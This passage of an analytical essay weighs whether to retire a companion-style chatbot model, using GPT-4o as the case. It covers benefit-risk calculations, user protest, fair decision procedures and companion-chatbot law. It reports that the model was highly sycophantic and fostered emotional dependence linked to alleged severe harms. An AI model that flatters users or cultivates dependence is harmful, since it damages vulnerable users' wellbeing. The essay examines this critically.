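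A one-year sum can't follow these changes. *Quantitative analytical frameworks for benefit-risk assessment in health technology assessment* (Suzumura, Bortoluzzi and colleagues, 2026) describes Markov models, which suit longer periods. Such a model would move users each month between states such as attached, adjusted and harmed, and add up the healthy years lost.

The tie also depends on users being spared the loss altogether if the model is kept. If the company is going to retire it next year anyway, keeping it until then loses 1,600 healthy years to harm, and retiring it loses up to 1,600 more.

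Abrupt removal adds only eight severe harms, or 160 healthy years, which would change the decision only if the options were otherwise nearly equal. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would harm 80 people, as many as keeping the model for a year would. A company that gives cultivated attachment half weight should still count these harms in full, because a suicide is no less bad when a product encouraged the attachment behind it. The loss from retiring would then be 800 + 160 = 960 healthy years.

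### When restricted access wins

Suppose restricted access would keep 80% of the benefit to attached users and prevent 60% of the severe harm. The users would keep 1,280 healthy years and the remaining harm would remove 640, so restricted access would be better than retirement by 640 healthy years. Full access is no better than retirement, because its benefit and harm are equal.

Restricted access remains the best option over a wide range of excess harm rates, from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 5,000. Below that range, the restrictions remove more benefit than harm, so full access is better. Above it, the harm that remains under restricted access outweighs the remaining benefit, so retirement is better.

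The restrictions must remove a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. A screen that turned away 40% of users at random would leave 960 healthy years gained and 960 lost, no better than either extreme. A long application form might deter people who use the model safely but not those at risk. If half of the benefit and 70% of the harm remained, restricted access would be 320 healthy years worse than either extreme.

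The company would need a fairly good screen to prevent 60% of the harm by shutting out the riskiest fifth of users. It would turn away 160,000 people to protect 48, or more than 3,300 for each person protected. Given one user who would be harmed and one who wouldn't, the screen would need to rate the first as riskier about 78% of the time, if risk scores follow bell curves. *New Algorithms Improving PML Risk Stratification in MS Patients Treated With Natalizumab* combined an antibody test with patients' relapse rates into a screen that would rate a patient who developed PML as riskier than one who didn't 85% of the time. OpenAI hasn't published error rates for its distress detector, so outsiders can't tell whether it comes close to 78%.

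The company might do better to choose which users to move by how much they would lose. In the example, 720,000 people lose nothing by switching to the replacement. If attached users are no more prone to harm than other users, moving only those 720,000 would prevent 72 of the 80 cases without any loss of healthy years. It would prevent none if all 80 cases occur among attached users.

The drug alosetron shows the advantage of choosing people by how much they gain. Lynd, Najafzadeh and colleagues (2010) simulated a year of treatment in *Using the Incremental Net Benefit Framework for Quantitative Benefit-Risk Analysis* and measured net benefit in a unit similar to the QALY. The net benefit was about 36 units per 1,000 patients with severe symptoms and 18 per 1,000 with mild symptoms, though the true figure for the mild group could be zero.

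### The same facts under different rules

So far the example has added everything up. The next table applies other rules to a choice between full access and retirement, assuming the service has 800 million users. The comparison of largest claims appears twice because it gives opposite answers for the harm people actually suffer and the risk each of them faced beforehand. Limited aggregation here uses the harm people actually suffer.

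| Rule | What it compares | Starting figures | Harm rate halved | Harm rate doubled | No excess harm | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage count | 0.1% of users with the rest | Retire | Retire | Retire | Retire | Only numbers of users matter |
| Sum | 1,600 with 1,600 | Tie | Keep | Retire | Keep | A week lost by 1,000 people is as bad as 20 years lost by one |
| Largest claim, after the harm | 0.02 with 20 | Retire | Retire | Retire | Keep | Small losses to different people never add up against a larger one |
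| Largest claim, before the harm | 0.02 with 0.002 | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep | A small chance of a severe harm counts as a small loss |
| Limited aggregation | 0.02 with 20 | Retire | Retire | Retire | Keep | A week is too little to count against 20 years |

Three of the five rules support retirement on the starting figures, but a company shouldn't treat them as three independent reasons to retire the model. The usage count would lead to retirement even if the model were harmless. The other two rules both assume that lost weeks shouldn't be added up and weighed against a ruined life, and someone who rejects that assumption has no reason to follow either of them.

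Before anyone is harmed, each user has a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing 20 healthy years, an expected loss of 0.002 years. An attached user would be certain to lose ten times as much, 0.02 years, if the company retired the model, so she has the strongest claim. But if the company can identify people whose risk is above 1 in 1,000, their expected loss would be larger than hers. The company would then have to protect them by blocking their access to the model or, if it couldn't, by retiring it.

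The result under limited aggregation depends on how the losses are spread. Suppose 800 attached users would each lose a full healthy year and the others would share the remaining 800 years of loss. The rule might count those 800 users' losses but not the rest, and retirement would still win by 1,600 years to 800. Now suppose the model's excess harm came from 3,200 psychotic episodes that each took away half a healthy year, which is still 1,600 years in total. A lost week might be serious enough to count against six lost months, and the rule would then give a tie.

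Among these rules, only the sum favours the restricted access described above. Restricted access would still leave 32 people severely harmed, which rules it out if we compare the largest claims after the harm. If we compare them before the harm, full access is the best option, because even the 160,000 people the screen turned away would have had a risk of only 3 in 10,000.

Health services also sometimes depart from a plain sum. POST explains that England's drug assessors multiply health gains by 1.2 or 1.7 for patients who lose the most healthy life to their illness. Multiplying the severe harms by 1.7 would raise the loss from keeping the model to 2,720, which would favour retirement.

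### What the company could find out, and what that is worth

The share of attached users is the easiest input to measure. If it is near 10%, a random survey of 2,000 users would estimate it to within about 1.3 percentage points. Naito suggests inferring attachment from sustained daily use and repeated returns after a retirement notice, which would not require anyone to read conversations. Paying a random sample of users to go without the model could show within about three months how large the loss is, but not how many people the removal would severely harm.

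The excess harm rate is much harder to measure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula for how much a clean safety test should change our minds. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 in 10,000 prompts or 1 in 20,000, and we think the two equally likely. After 520 prompts with no harmful answer, we should still put the chance of the higher rate at 49%. Shifting the odds tenfold would take about 46,000 clean prompts, and the result would still apply only to single answers.

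Records of real use would be more relevant, but even 800,000 people would produce few cases of severe harm. Suppose the company moved a random half of them to the replacement for a year, then counted 160 severe harms with the old model and 120 with the new one. The old model's estimated excess would be 1 in 10,000 people, but the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 1.8 in 10,000, a range that includes the break-even rate.

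Health economists put an upper limit on the value of such research by calculating the expected value of perfect information. *Cost-Effectiveness of App-Guided Self-Management for Posttraumatic Stress* calculates it for an app in Sweden. In the retirement example, suppose the excess harm rate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5 in 10,000. Keeping the model would mean losing 800 or 2,400 healthy years, an average of 1,600, which is the same loss as retiring it. If the company knew the rate, it would keep the model at the lower rate and retire it at the higher one, for an average loss of 1,200. Knowing the rate would therefore save 400 healthy years on average.

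However, people come to harm while the company waits. If it kept the model available during the research, the harm would outweigh the value of any answer that took more than four months, and even a year-long trial of every user might not give a clear answer.

Research on attached users' losses would help sooner. If each of them is equally likely to lose 0.01 or 0.03 healthy years, knowing which is also worth 400 healthy years, and it is worth waiting up to six months to find out. A company in this position should measure the loss first. It could restrict access meanwhile, which would reduce the harm from waiting if the screen worked.

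The company can't learn from a study how much weight to give cultivated attachment, or whether a thousand lost weeks are as bad as one person losing 20 years. Those are moral choices, and so is whether to judge a risk before or after it causes harm. The figure of 20 healthy years is also partly a moral choice, because researchers can count how long people are ill, but someone has to decide how bad a year of psychosis is compared with a year of life. The company itself decides how long the model would otherwise stay available, which changed the result more than most inputs did.

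## Who decides, and how organised users are heard

OpenAI alone decided to retire GPT-4o, but it heard far more from some of the people affected than from others. Wu collected posts from 6,270 accounts, fewer than one for every 100,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. Those posts had drawn more than 58 million views. How vocal a group is depends partly on what its members stand to lose, but also on how easily they can organise and whether they can get what they want elsewhere.

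### Who organises and who doesn't

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why people who share an interest often do nothing about it. If a campaign succeeds, everyone benefits whether or not they helped, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Suppose one more post raises the chance that a company keeps an old model by one in a million. Writing that post is worth half a cent to a user who would pay $5,000 to keep the model, while arguing for retirement is worth a ten-thousandth of a cent to a user who would gain a dollar from a shorter menu.

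On these figures, taking part isn't worth the effort even for an attached user. Olson thought small groups often get past this problem because one member may care enough to do the work alone. For example, a single volunteer built and maintains a library of more than 1,300 testimonies about GPT-4o, according to a case file that the #Keep4o Community (2026) sent to OpenAI. Larger groups have to offer something that only participants get. For a grieving user, the company of people who don't laugh at her may be enough. Users who would simply like fewer models to choose from have no similar reason to organise.

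The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. When a few people gain a lot and everyone else loses a little, he expected the few to get their way, because the rest hardly notice. Keeping a harmless old model fits this description. When one small group gains at another's expense, both organise and fight. GPT-4o is closer to the second case, because harmed users and their families have lawyers and a support group. In its *TJLP Statement on OpenAI Retiring Dangerous ChatGPT 4o Model* (2026), Tech Justice Law Project, which brought more than half of the coordinated lawsuits, called the retirement a victory for the families who had spoken out.

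Lawsuits and user campaigns both leave people out. American injury lawyers usually work for a share of the damages, so they look for provable deaths and severe injuries. Someone who drifted away from his friends because he preferred a chatbot has no case worth bringing. Users attached to a model can rarely sue over losing it, so they depend on publicity, and those heard are mostly the ones willing to describe their feelings to strangers.

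People who don't know they are at risk don't campaign online or hire lawyers. A man who will have his first manic episode next spring has no reason to join a support group today. Wilson noticed that advocates sometimes take up the cause of such people, as Ralph Nader did when he campaigned for safer cars on behalf of drivers who had not yet crashed. Nader later founded Public Citizen, the group that opposed alosetron. Legislators and state attorneys general now do some of this work for chatbot users. But advocates need public attention too, and one shocking transcript attracts more of it than an estimate of how often harm occurs.

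An organised group can also make its evidence sound more representative than it is. The Keep4o case file says that 94% of users reported reduced trust in ChatGPT, but campaigners recruited the 645 respondents to its main survey. A company that wants to know what is at stake for all its users has to seek out those who haven't written to it.

### Why users protest instead of leaving

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. Someone who dislikes a new brand of coffee usually buys another, but nobody else sold the GPT-4o that people used in ChatGPT. A subscriber who cancelled would lose the other models and still not get GPT-4o back, so protest was the only response that might work.

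Wu's data fit this account. Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives to GPT-4o or ways of moving to them. Lai found the most talk of rights in posts that described coercion, and cites earlier research on social media platforms which found that users were more likely to protest together when a company made decisions unilaterally, offered few ways to be heard and had become hard to leave.

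Hirschman also worried that when leaving is easy, the customers who care most about quality may go first, and the organisation then loses its best critics. This makes a fall in complaints hard to interpret. Posts about GPT-4o peaked around its retirement in February 2026 and then declined. Some users had probably adjusted to a newer model, while others had given up or rebuilt their companion elsewhere. OpenAI can't work out the size of each group from the number of complaints.

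### New Coke and Google Reader

Coca-Cola learned in 1985 how badly an average can mislead. It tested versions of a sweeter recipe on nearly 200,000 people, who preferred it to the old one by about 55% to 45% in blind tests. Most also said they would buy it if it were sold as Coca-Cola, but 10–12% were angry at the idea, and some of them said they might stop drinking Coke. In focus groups this minority turned other people against the change, but executives trusted the surveys more, where each person answered alone.

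Coca-Cola replaced its old drink with a new recipe on 23 April. By June it was getting about 1,500 calls a day on its telephone line, up from 400. On 11 July it announced that the old recipe would return as Coca-Cola Classic. By the end of the year, Classic was outselling the new drink.

Coca-Cola's taste tests measured which drink people liked better when they sipped both, not how they would feel if they could never buy the old one again. A 55% majority can prefer the new recipe while a tenth of customers care intensely about the old one, and Coca-Cola had evidence of both. An AI company makes the same mistake if it retires a model because most people prefer the successor's answers in side-by-side comparisons.

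The protest was also an imperfect measure. Gay Mullins, who founded the best-known group campaigning for the old drink, reportedly failed to identify it in blind tests or preferred the new one. His attachment could still have been real, just as a widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for an identical copy. If some GPT-4o users feel the same way, no improvement in the successor's replies will satisfy them.

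Google took the opposite course with Google Reader, a free service that collected new articles from the websites a person followed. On 13 March 2013 Google announced that it would close Reader on 1 July because use had declined. It did so even though a petition to keep Reader passed 100,000 signatures within days and eventually reached about 150,000.

Google, like OpenAI with GPT-4o, had helped cause the decline in use that it cited. In 2011, to promote its new social network, it had removed the features that let Reader's users share articles with one another. Google did not publish how many people still used Reader, so outsiders could not judge whether 150,000 signatures represented most of them or very few.

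But Reader's users had 110 days to switch to another service, and Google let them download the list of sites they followed in a standard format that rival services could read. One rival, Feedly, said it gained half a million users in the first two days. Google's refusal therefore did less damage than the petition suggested, although critics still bring up Reader when Google asks people to rely on a new product. ChatGPT users, by contrast, can export their old conversations but not the model.

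What customers do after a company reverses a decision can show how widely they share the protesters' view. Coca-Cola Classic quickly became more popular than New Coke, so the protesters of 1985 had represented a large part of the market. GPT-4o's share of daily users fell to 0.1% within six months of its return, though by then it was available only to subscribers and was not the default. The protesters of August 2025 probably represented a small group with a strong attachment, which may still deserve protection, but for reasons other than broad support.

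### What a reversal teaches

OpenAI's decision to restore GPT-4o in August 2025 looks like the correction of a mistake. The company had removed the model without notice and had not understood how much some people relied on it. It learned this from the protest and could not have learned it from its usage figures. Companies that never gave in to angry customers would not correct errors like this one.

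OpenAI seems to have learned to give users more notice. According to its *Model Release Notes*, it announced in May 2026 that the reasoning model o3 would leave ChatGPT in 90 days and GPT-4.5 in 30. GPT-4o's users were given 15 days in February. OpenAI gave no reason for the longer periods, so we can't be sure that the protest caused them.

The reversal may also have encouraged users to protest again, since it showed them that enough complaints could bring a model back within days. They filled Altman's October livestream with questions about GPT-4o and posted more than ever when OpenAI removed the model a second time. Users of other companies' models have borrowed their arguments. *The Hidden Cost of Forced Deprecation*, a post on Google's developer forum, cites the Keep4o movement's submission to a United Nations dialogue on AI governance and makes the same complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro.

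Outcry becomes less informative if companies reward it. Suppose a company keeps any model whose petition reaches 20,000 signatures. The first petition to succeed may reflect real attachment, but the organisers of the next one will know the target and will recruit friends and sympathisers until they reach it.

Long notice gives opponents time to organise, so a company that fears a campaign may wrongly conclude that it should announce a retirement late. People briefed on the decision told the Journal, in the report carried by To Vima, that OpenAI staff had worked on how to announce the second retirement respectfully because they expected some users to be upset. The staff may have done this out of consideration for users, to limit the protest, or both.

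Families of people GPT-4o allegedly harmed see the reversal as the mistake. Tech Justice Law Project complains that OpenAI brought back a dangerous model after withdrawing it, then profited by offering it only to subscribers. Attached users were also better placed to influence the decision. They reached Altman within a day, while the first wrongful-death lawsuit over a ChatGPT user's suicide came on 26 August, two weeks after GPT-4o had returned to the menu.

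OpenAI could have corrected its error without rewarding the outcry so much. It could have apologised for the lack of notice and restored GPT-4o for a fixed six months. Instead it restored the model with no end date, which gave campaigners a reason to keep up the pressure.

### Four conditions for a fair decision

People who disagree about whether GPT-4o should have stayed might still agree on how OpenAI should have decided. The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin faced a similar problem in the 1990s with American health insurers. These were private companies that refused to pay for some treatments, and patients and doctors could not agree on principles for deciding which. Daniels and Sabin argued that such decisions are legitimate if they meet four conditions:

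- The organisation publishes its decisions and the reasons for them.
- Fair-minded people who want terms that everyone can justify to one another would accept those reasons as relevant.
- People can challenge a decision, and the organisation can revise it in the light of new evidence or arguments.
- Someone makes sure that the organisation meets the other three conditions.

The table applies them to the retirement of GPT-4o in February 2026.

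| Condition | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Public reasons | OpenAI published low use and improved successors as its reasons, but officials reportedly also cited harm | Partly |
| Relevant reasons | Low use, better successors and harm all matter to users | Mostly |
| Appeal | Users could post, petition and email, but OpenAI had no procedure for reviewing the decision | No |
| Enforcement | No outside body had the job of checking how OpenAI decided | No |

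Campaigners argued against the wrong reason because the published reasons for the retirement differed from the reported ones. The Keep4o case file proposes that OpenAI freeze GPT-4o, charge extra for it and limit each user's daily text, with suggested limits of 50,000 tokens (pieces of words) on a basic plan and 200,000 on a premium one. This answers the point about low use but not the concern about harm, since the heaviest users could keep using the model.

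OpenAI may have had a legal motive for not citing harm as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. California courts generally let juries hear about a manufacturer's later safety improvements in strict product liability cases, so a public statement that the model was too dangerous to keep might have helped the people suing the company. Tech Justice Law Project alleges that OpenAI retired the model to limit its liability before selling shares to the public. It points out that the announcement came one day before a judge allowed the lawsuits to proceed together. The timing is weak evidence for this allegation, because the successor models OpenAI gave as its reason were also ready by then.

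If OpenAI's real aim was to avoid liability, the second condition is harder to meet. A fair-minded user could accept that a company must limit its costs, but not that it should take away something she relies on to protect its share price. However, if OpenAI feared lawsuits because it believed the model was hurting people, the underlying reason would be relevant.

Users had no appeal procedure, so they looked to outside authorities. Campaigners prepared their accessibility survey for the justice departments of California and Delaware, which supervise the nonprofit foundation that controls OpenAI. In May 2026 the campaigners sent the case file to several OpenAI teams and asked for a written reply within three weeks. In the file, they complain that OpenAI had not answered the community until then.

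The standard was designed for health insurers, but it can arguably be applied to a chatbot company too. For some users, and for people the model might harm, the stakes are closer to those of a medical decision than to those of a publisher letting a novel go out of print, where nobody expects a right of appeal. OpenAI could also meet most of the standard at little expense by publishing all of its main reasons, accepting written objections for a few weeks and answering the best of them.

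A more serious weakness is that a company could satisfy all four conditions and still hear only from people who know they have something at stake, because Daniels and Sabin did not make participation by those affected a separate requirement. Wu argues that users should have a defined role before major changes, since they know how a model works in their lives and the company doesn't. That would help attached users but do little for people who don't know they are at risk.

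### Advisers and public hearings

In October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of outside specialists in psychology, psychiatry and technology (*Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, 2025). The council's job is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. OpenAI wrote in the announcement, "We remain responsible for the decisions we make."

One council member, Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, told the Journal that GPT-4o was very sycophantic and "kept a lot of people glued to it". OpenAI says it consulted the council about supporting attached users. It has not published the council's advice or said whether it asked the council if the model should be retired. OpenAI chose the members for their expertise, so nobody on the council represents attached users or bereaved families.

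The council's influence is limited even when its members agree. In January 2026 they unanimously opposed a planned mode that would let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They feared it would encourage unhealthy dependence and that minors would get access. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* says the company kept developing the mode despite the warning from all eight. The public learned of the disagreement only because someone told a newspaper.

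The FDA's advisory committees also can't force a decision, but they work in the open. Before a meeting, the agency publishes both its own and the manufacturer's analysis of the evidence. Members of the public get time to speak, and the FDA asks them to disclose any payments from companies. The committee's outside experts then discuss the drug and usually vote in public. The FDA goes against the vote about a fifth of the time, and because everyone can see when it does, the vote has some force even though it is only advisory.

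Public hearings still favour people who are healthy, confident and well funded enough to attend, as the lobbying over alosetron showed. The FDA's patient-focused meetings are a partial remedy. Between 2013 and 2017 it held about two dozen, each on a disease or group of diseases, including one in 2015 on gut disorders such as IBS. It asked patients which symptoms troubled them most and what they thought of existing treatments, then published what they said. The meetings did not decide what happened to any particular drug, so patients had less reason to exaggerate and companies less reason to coach them.

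An AI company could hold similar meetings each year, when no retirement is pending. It should invite a random sample of users, including some who have stopped using the product, as well as families who say a chatbot harmed someone. It could also give one adviser the job of speaking for people who don't yet know they are at risk, along with access to the company's data on distress and the freedom to publish a dissent. Without that data, the adviser would have to rely on the same lawsuits and news stories as everyone else.

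### What the law requires

Several governments have recently passed laws about companion chatbots. These laws deal mainly with deception, suicide and child protection. The table compares them with an older European law on digital services.

| Law | In force | Main duties | Notice before a company retires one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's law on AI companions | November 2025 | Remind users that they are not talking to a person; have a protocol for suicidal users | None |
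| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | The same, with extra protection for minors | None |
| China's measures on human-like AI | July 2026 | Don't induce dependence; intervene in emergencies; handle complaints | Only if the whole service ends |
| EU Digital Content Directive | January 2022 | Keep digital services in line with the contract | Sometimes, with a right to cancel |

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), became law on 13 October 2025. It covers systems that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that it applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available, not only to its developer. Built In includes ChatGPT among the products the law can cover, because people use ChatGPT for personal conversations. People can sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that injures them.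 But a company that had a proper suicide protocol and told its users they were talking to a machine could withdraw their companion overnight without breaking California's law or New York's.

China's measures address the problem more directly. Five government bodies issued them in April 2026, and they apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, according to the translation in City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that a provider must tell users before it stops the service, or promptly publish a notice if it can't tell them in advance. The provider must also let users copy their chat histories and give them a way to complain, with published response deadlines.

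According to the law firm, the duty of notice applies when a provider ends a service entirely. Replacing one model with another inside the same app probably does not trigger it, although a significant change in technology can require a new safety assessment. The measures also exclude work assistants and services that answer factual questions, and they appear not to cover foreign providers. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, so the threat of having its service suspended matters much more to a big company.

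The measures also forbid providers from indulging users excessively or inducing emotional dependence. A Chinese regulator could therefore conclude that the company should never have offered a model like GPT-4o in that form. In that case, the rules would require the company to manage the model's retirement better for attached users, but would give those users no argument for keeping it.

European subscribers may have the best claim to notice. Under the Digital Content Directive, a company can change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it up to standard only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. If the change makes the service worse for the consumer in more than a minor way, the company must tell her reasonably far in advance, and she can cancel without charge. But according to the directive's preamble, the effect should be judged objectively, by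 what is normal for services of that kind, so a court might well find that a newer and more capable model is no worse. Even if the subscriber won, the law would let her cancel the contract but wouldn't restore her access to GPT-4o.

OpenAI's terms of use contain a similar distinction. The company promises advance notice and a refund of unused fees if it discontinues its services, but ChatGPT continued when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from it.

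### A right to continuity

Some writers think the law should protect users from losing a model they have come to rely on. *Deprecation as dispossession*, a 2026 preprint by Luo and Chen Ying Claude, treats retirement as taking something away from people who already had it. In Wu's summary, the preprint argues that ending a model can disrupt established relationships and ways of working, and that existing law and ethics do not adequately address these losses. *The Deployment Problem* goes further, arguing that the effort users put into a model gives them an equitable interest, a stake that a court should recognise even without formal title. Removing the model without notice would then resemble constructive eviction, in which a landlord forces a tenant out by making the home unusable.

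The best argument for such a right is that the company makes the decision but users bear the consequences. *The Deprecation Grief Protocol* (2026) draws on public testimonies to describe people who dread losing a model, find its replacement inadequate, have to rebuild their working habits, or grieve for the model's voice. The company loses no money from these harms unless users cancel. Large customers can protect themselves by contract, as Wu points out, but individual subscribers have to accept the standard terms. A legal right would give them some of the protection that businesses can negotiate.

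Campaigners also appeal to disability law. In their survey, 65% of disabled respondents called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid, and the case file argues that its removal has a "disparate impact" under the Americans with Disabilities Act. This claim would be hard to win because American courts disagree about whether the Act covers online-only businesses, and its regulations do not generally require a shop to stock special goods for disabled customers. Even without a legal claim, someone who could show that no other model met their needs would have a strong moral claim to help.

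A right to keep a model forever would make every release a permanent obligation, so companies might release fewer models or write contracts that last only a few months. Courts would also have to decide what counts as the same model. OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly under one name, so a user attached to the March 2025 version might have lost it long before the retirement. The most serious problem is that such a right would oblige a company to keep supplying a product it believed was killing people, and one user's investment in a model can't entitle her to put strangers at risk.

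The comparison with eviction supports a more modest claim. In California, a landlord must generally give 60 days' notice to end the tenancy of someone who has lived in a home for a year. For many homes, the landlord also needs a legally accepted reason and must pay the tenant a month's rent, but taking the home off the rental market counts as one. Tenants get time, an explanation and some help with moving, but they still have to leave. By that standard, GPT-4o's subscribers should have had about four times as much notice as they got.

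A right of this kind could also cover how the relationship ends. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of discussions in five online communities about AI companions, found that no major platform had deliberately designed an ending for its users. It proposes endings that draw on research into grief and encourage people to take what they practised with a chatbot into their relationships with other people. That would suit a lonely user who wants human company, but someone content with her chatbot might find it patronising, so the company should make this help optional.

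Any right to notice would need an exception for danger. If a company discovered that a model was encouraging suicide, it should be able to withdraw the model the same day. But if the company alone decided when the exception applied, it could easily claim that a model was unsafe just to save money. The company should have to show its evidence to a regulator or an independent reviewer soon after the withdrawal, and restore access for the normal notice period if the evidence is inadequate.
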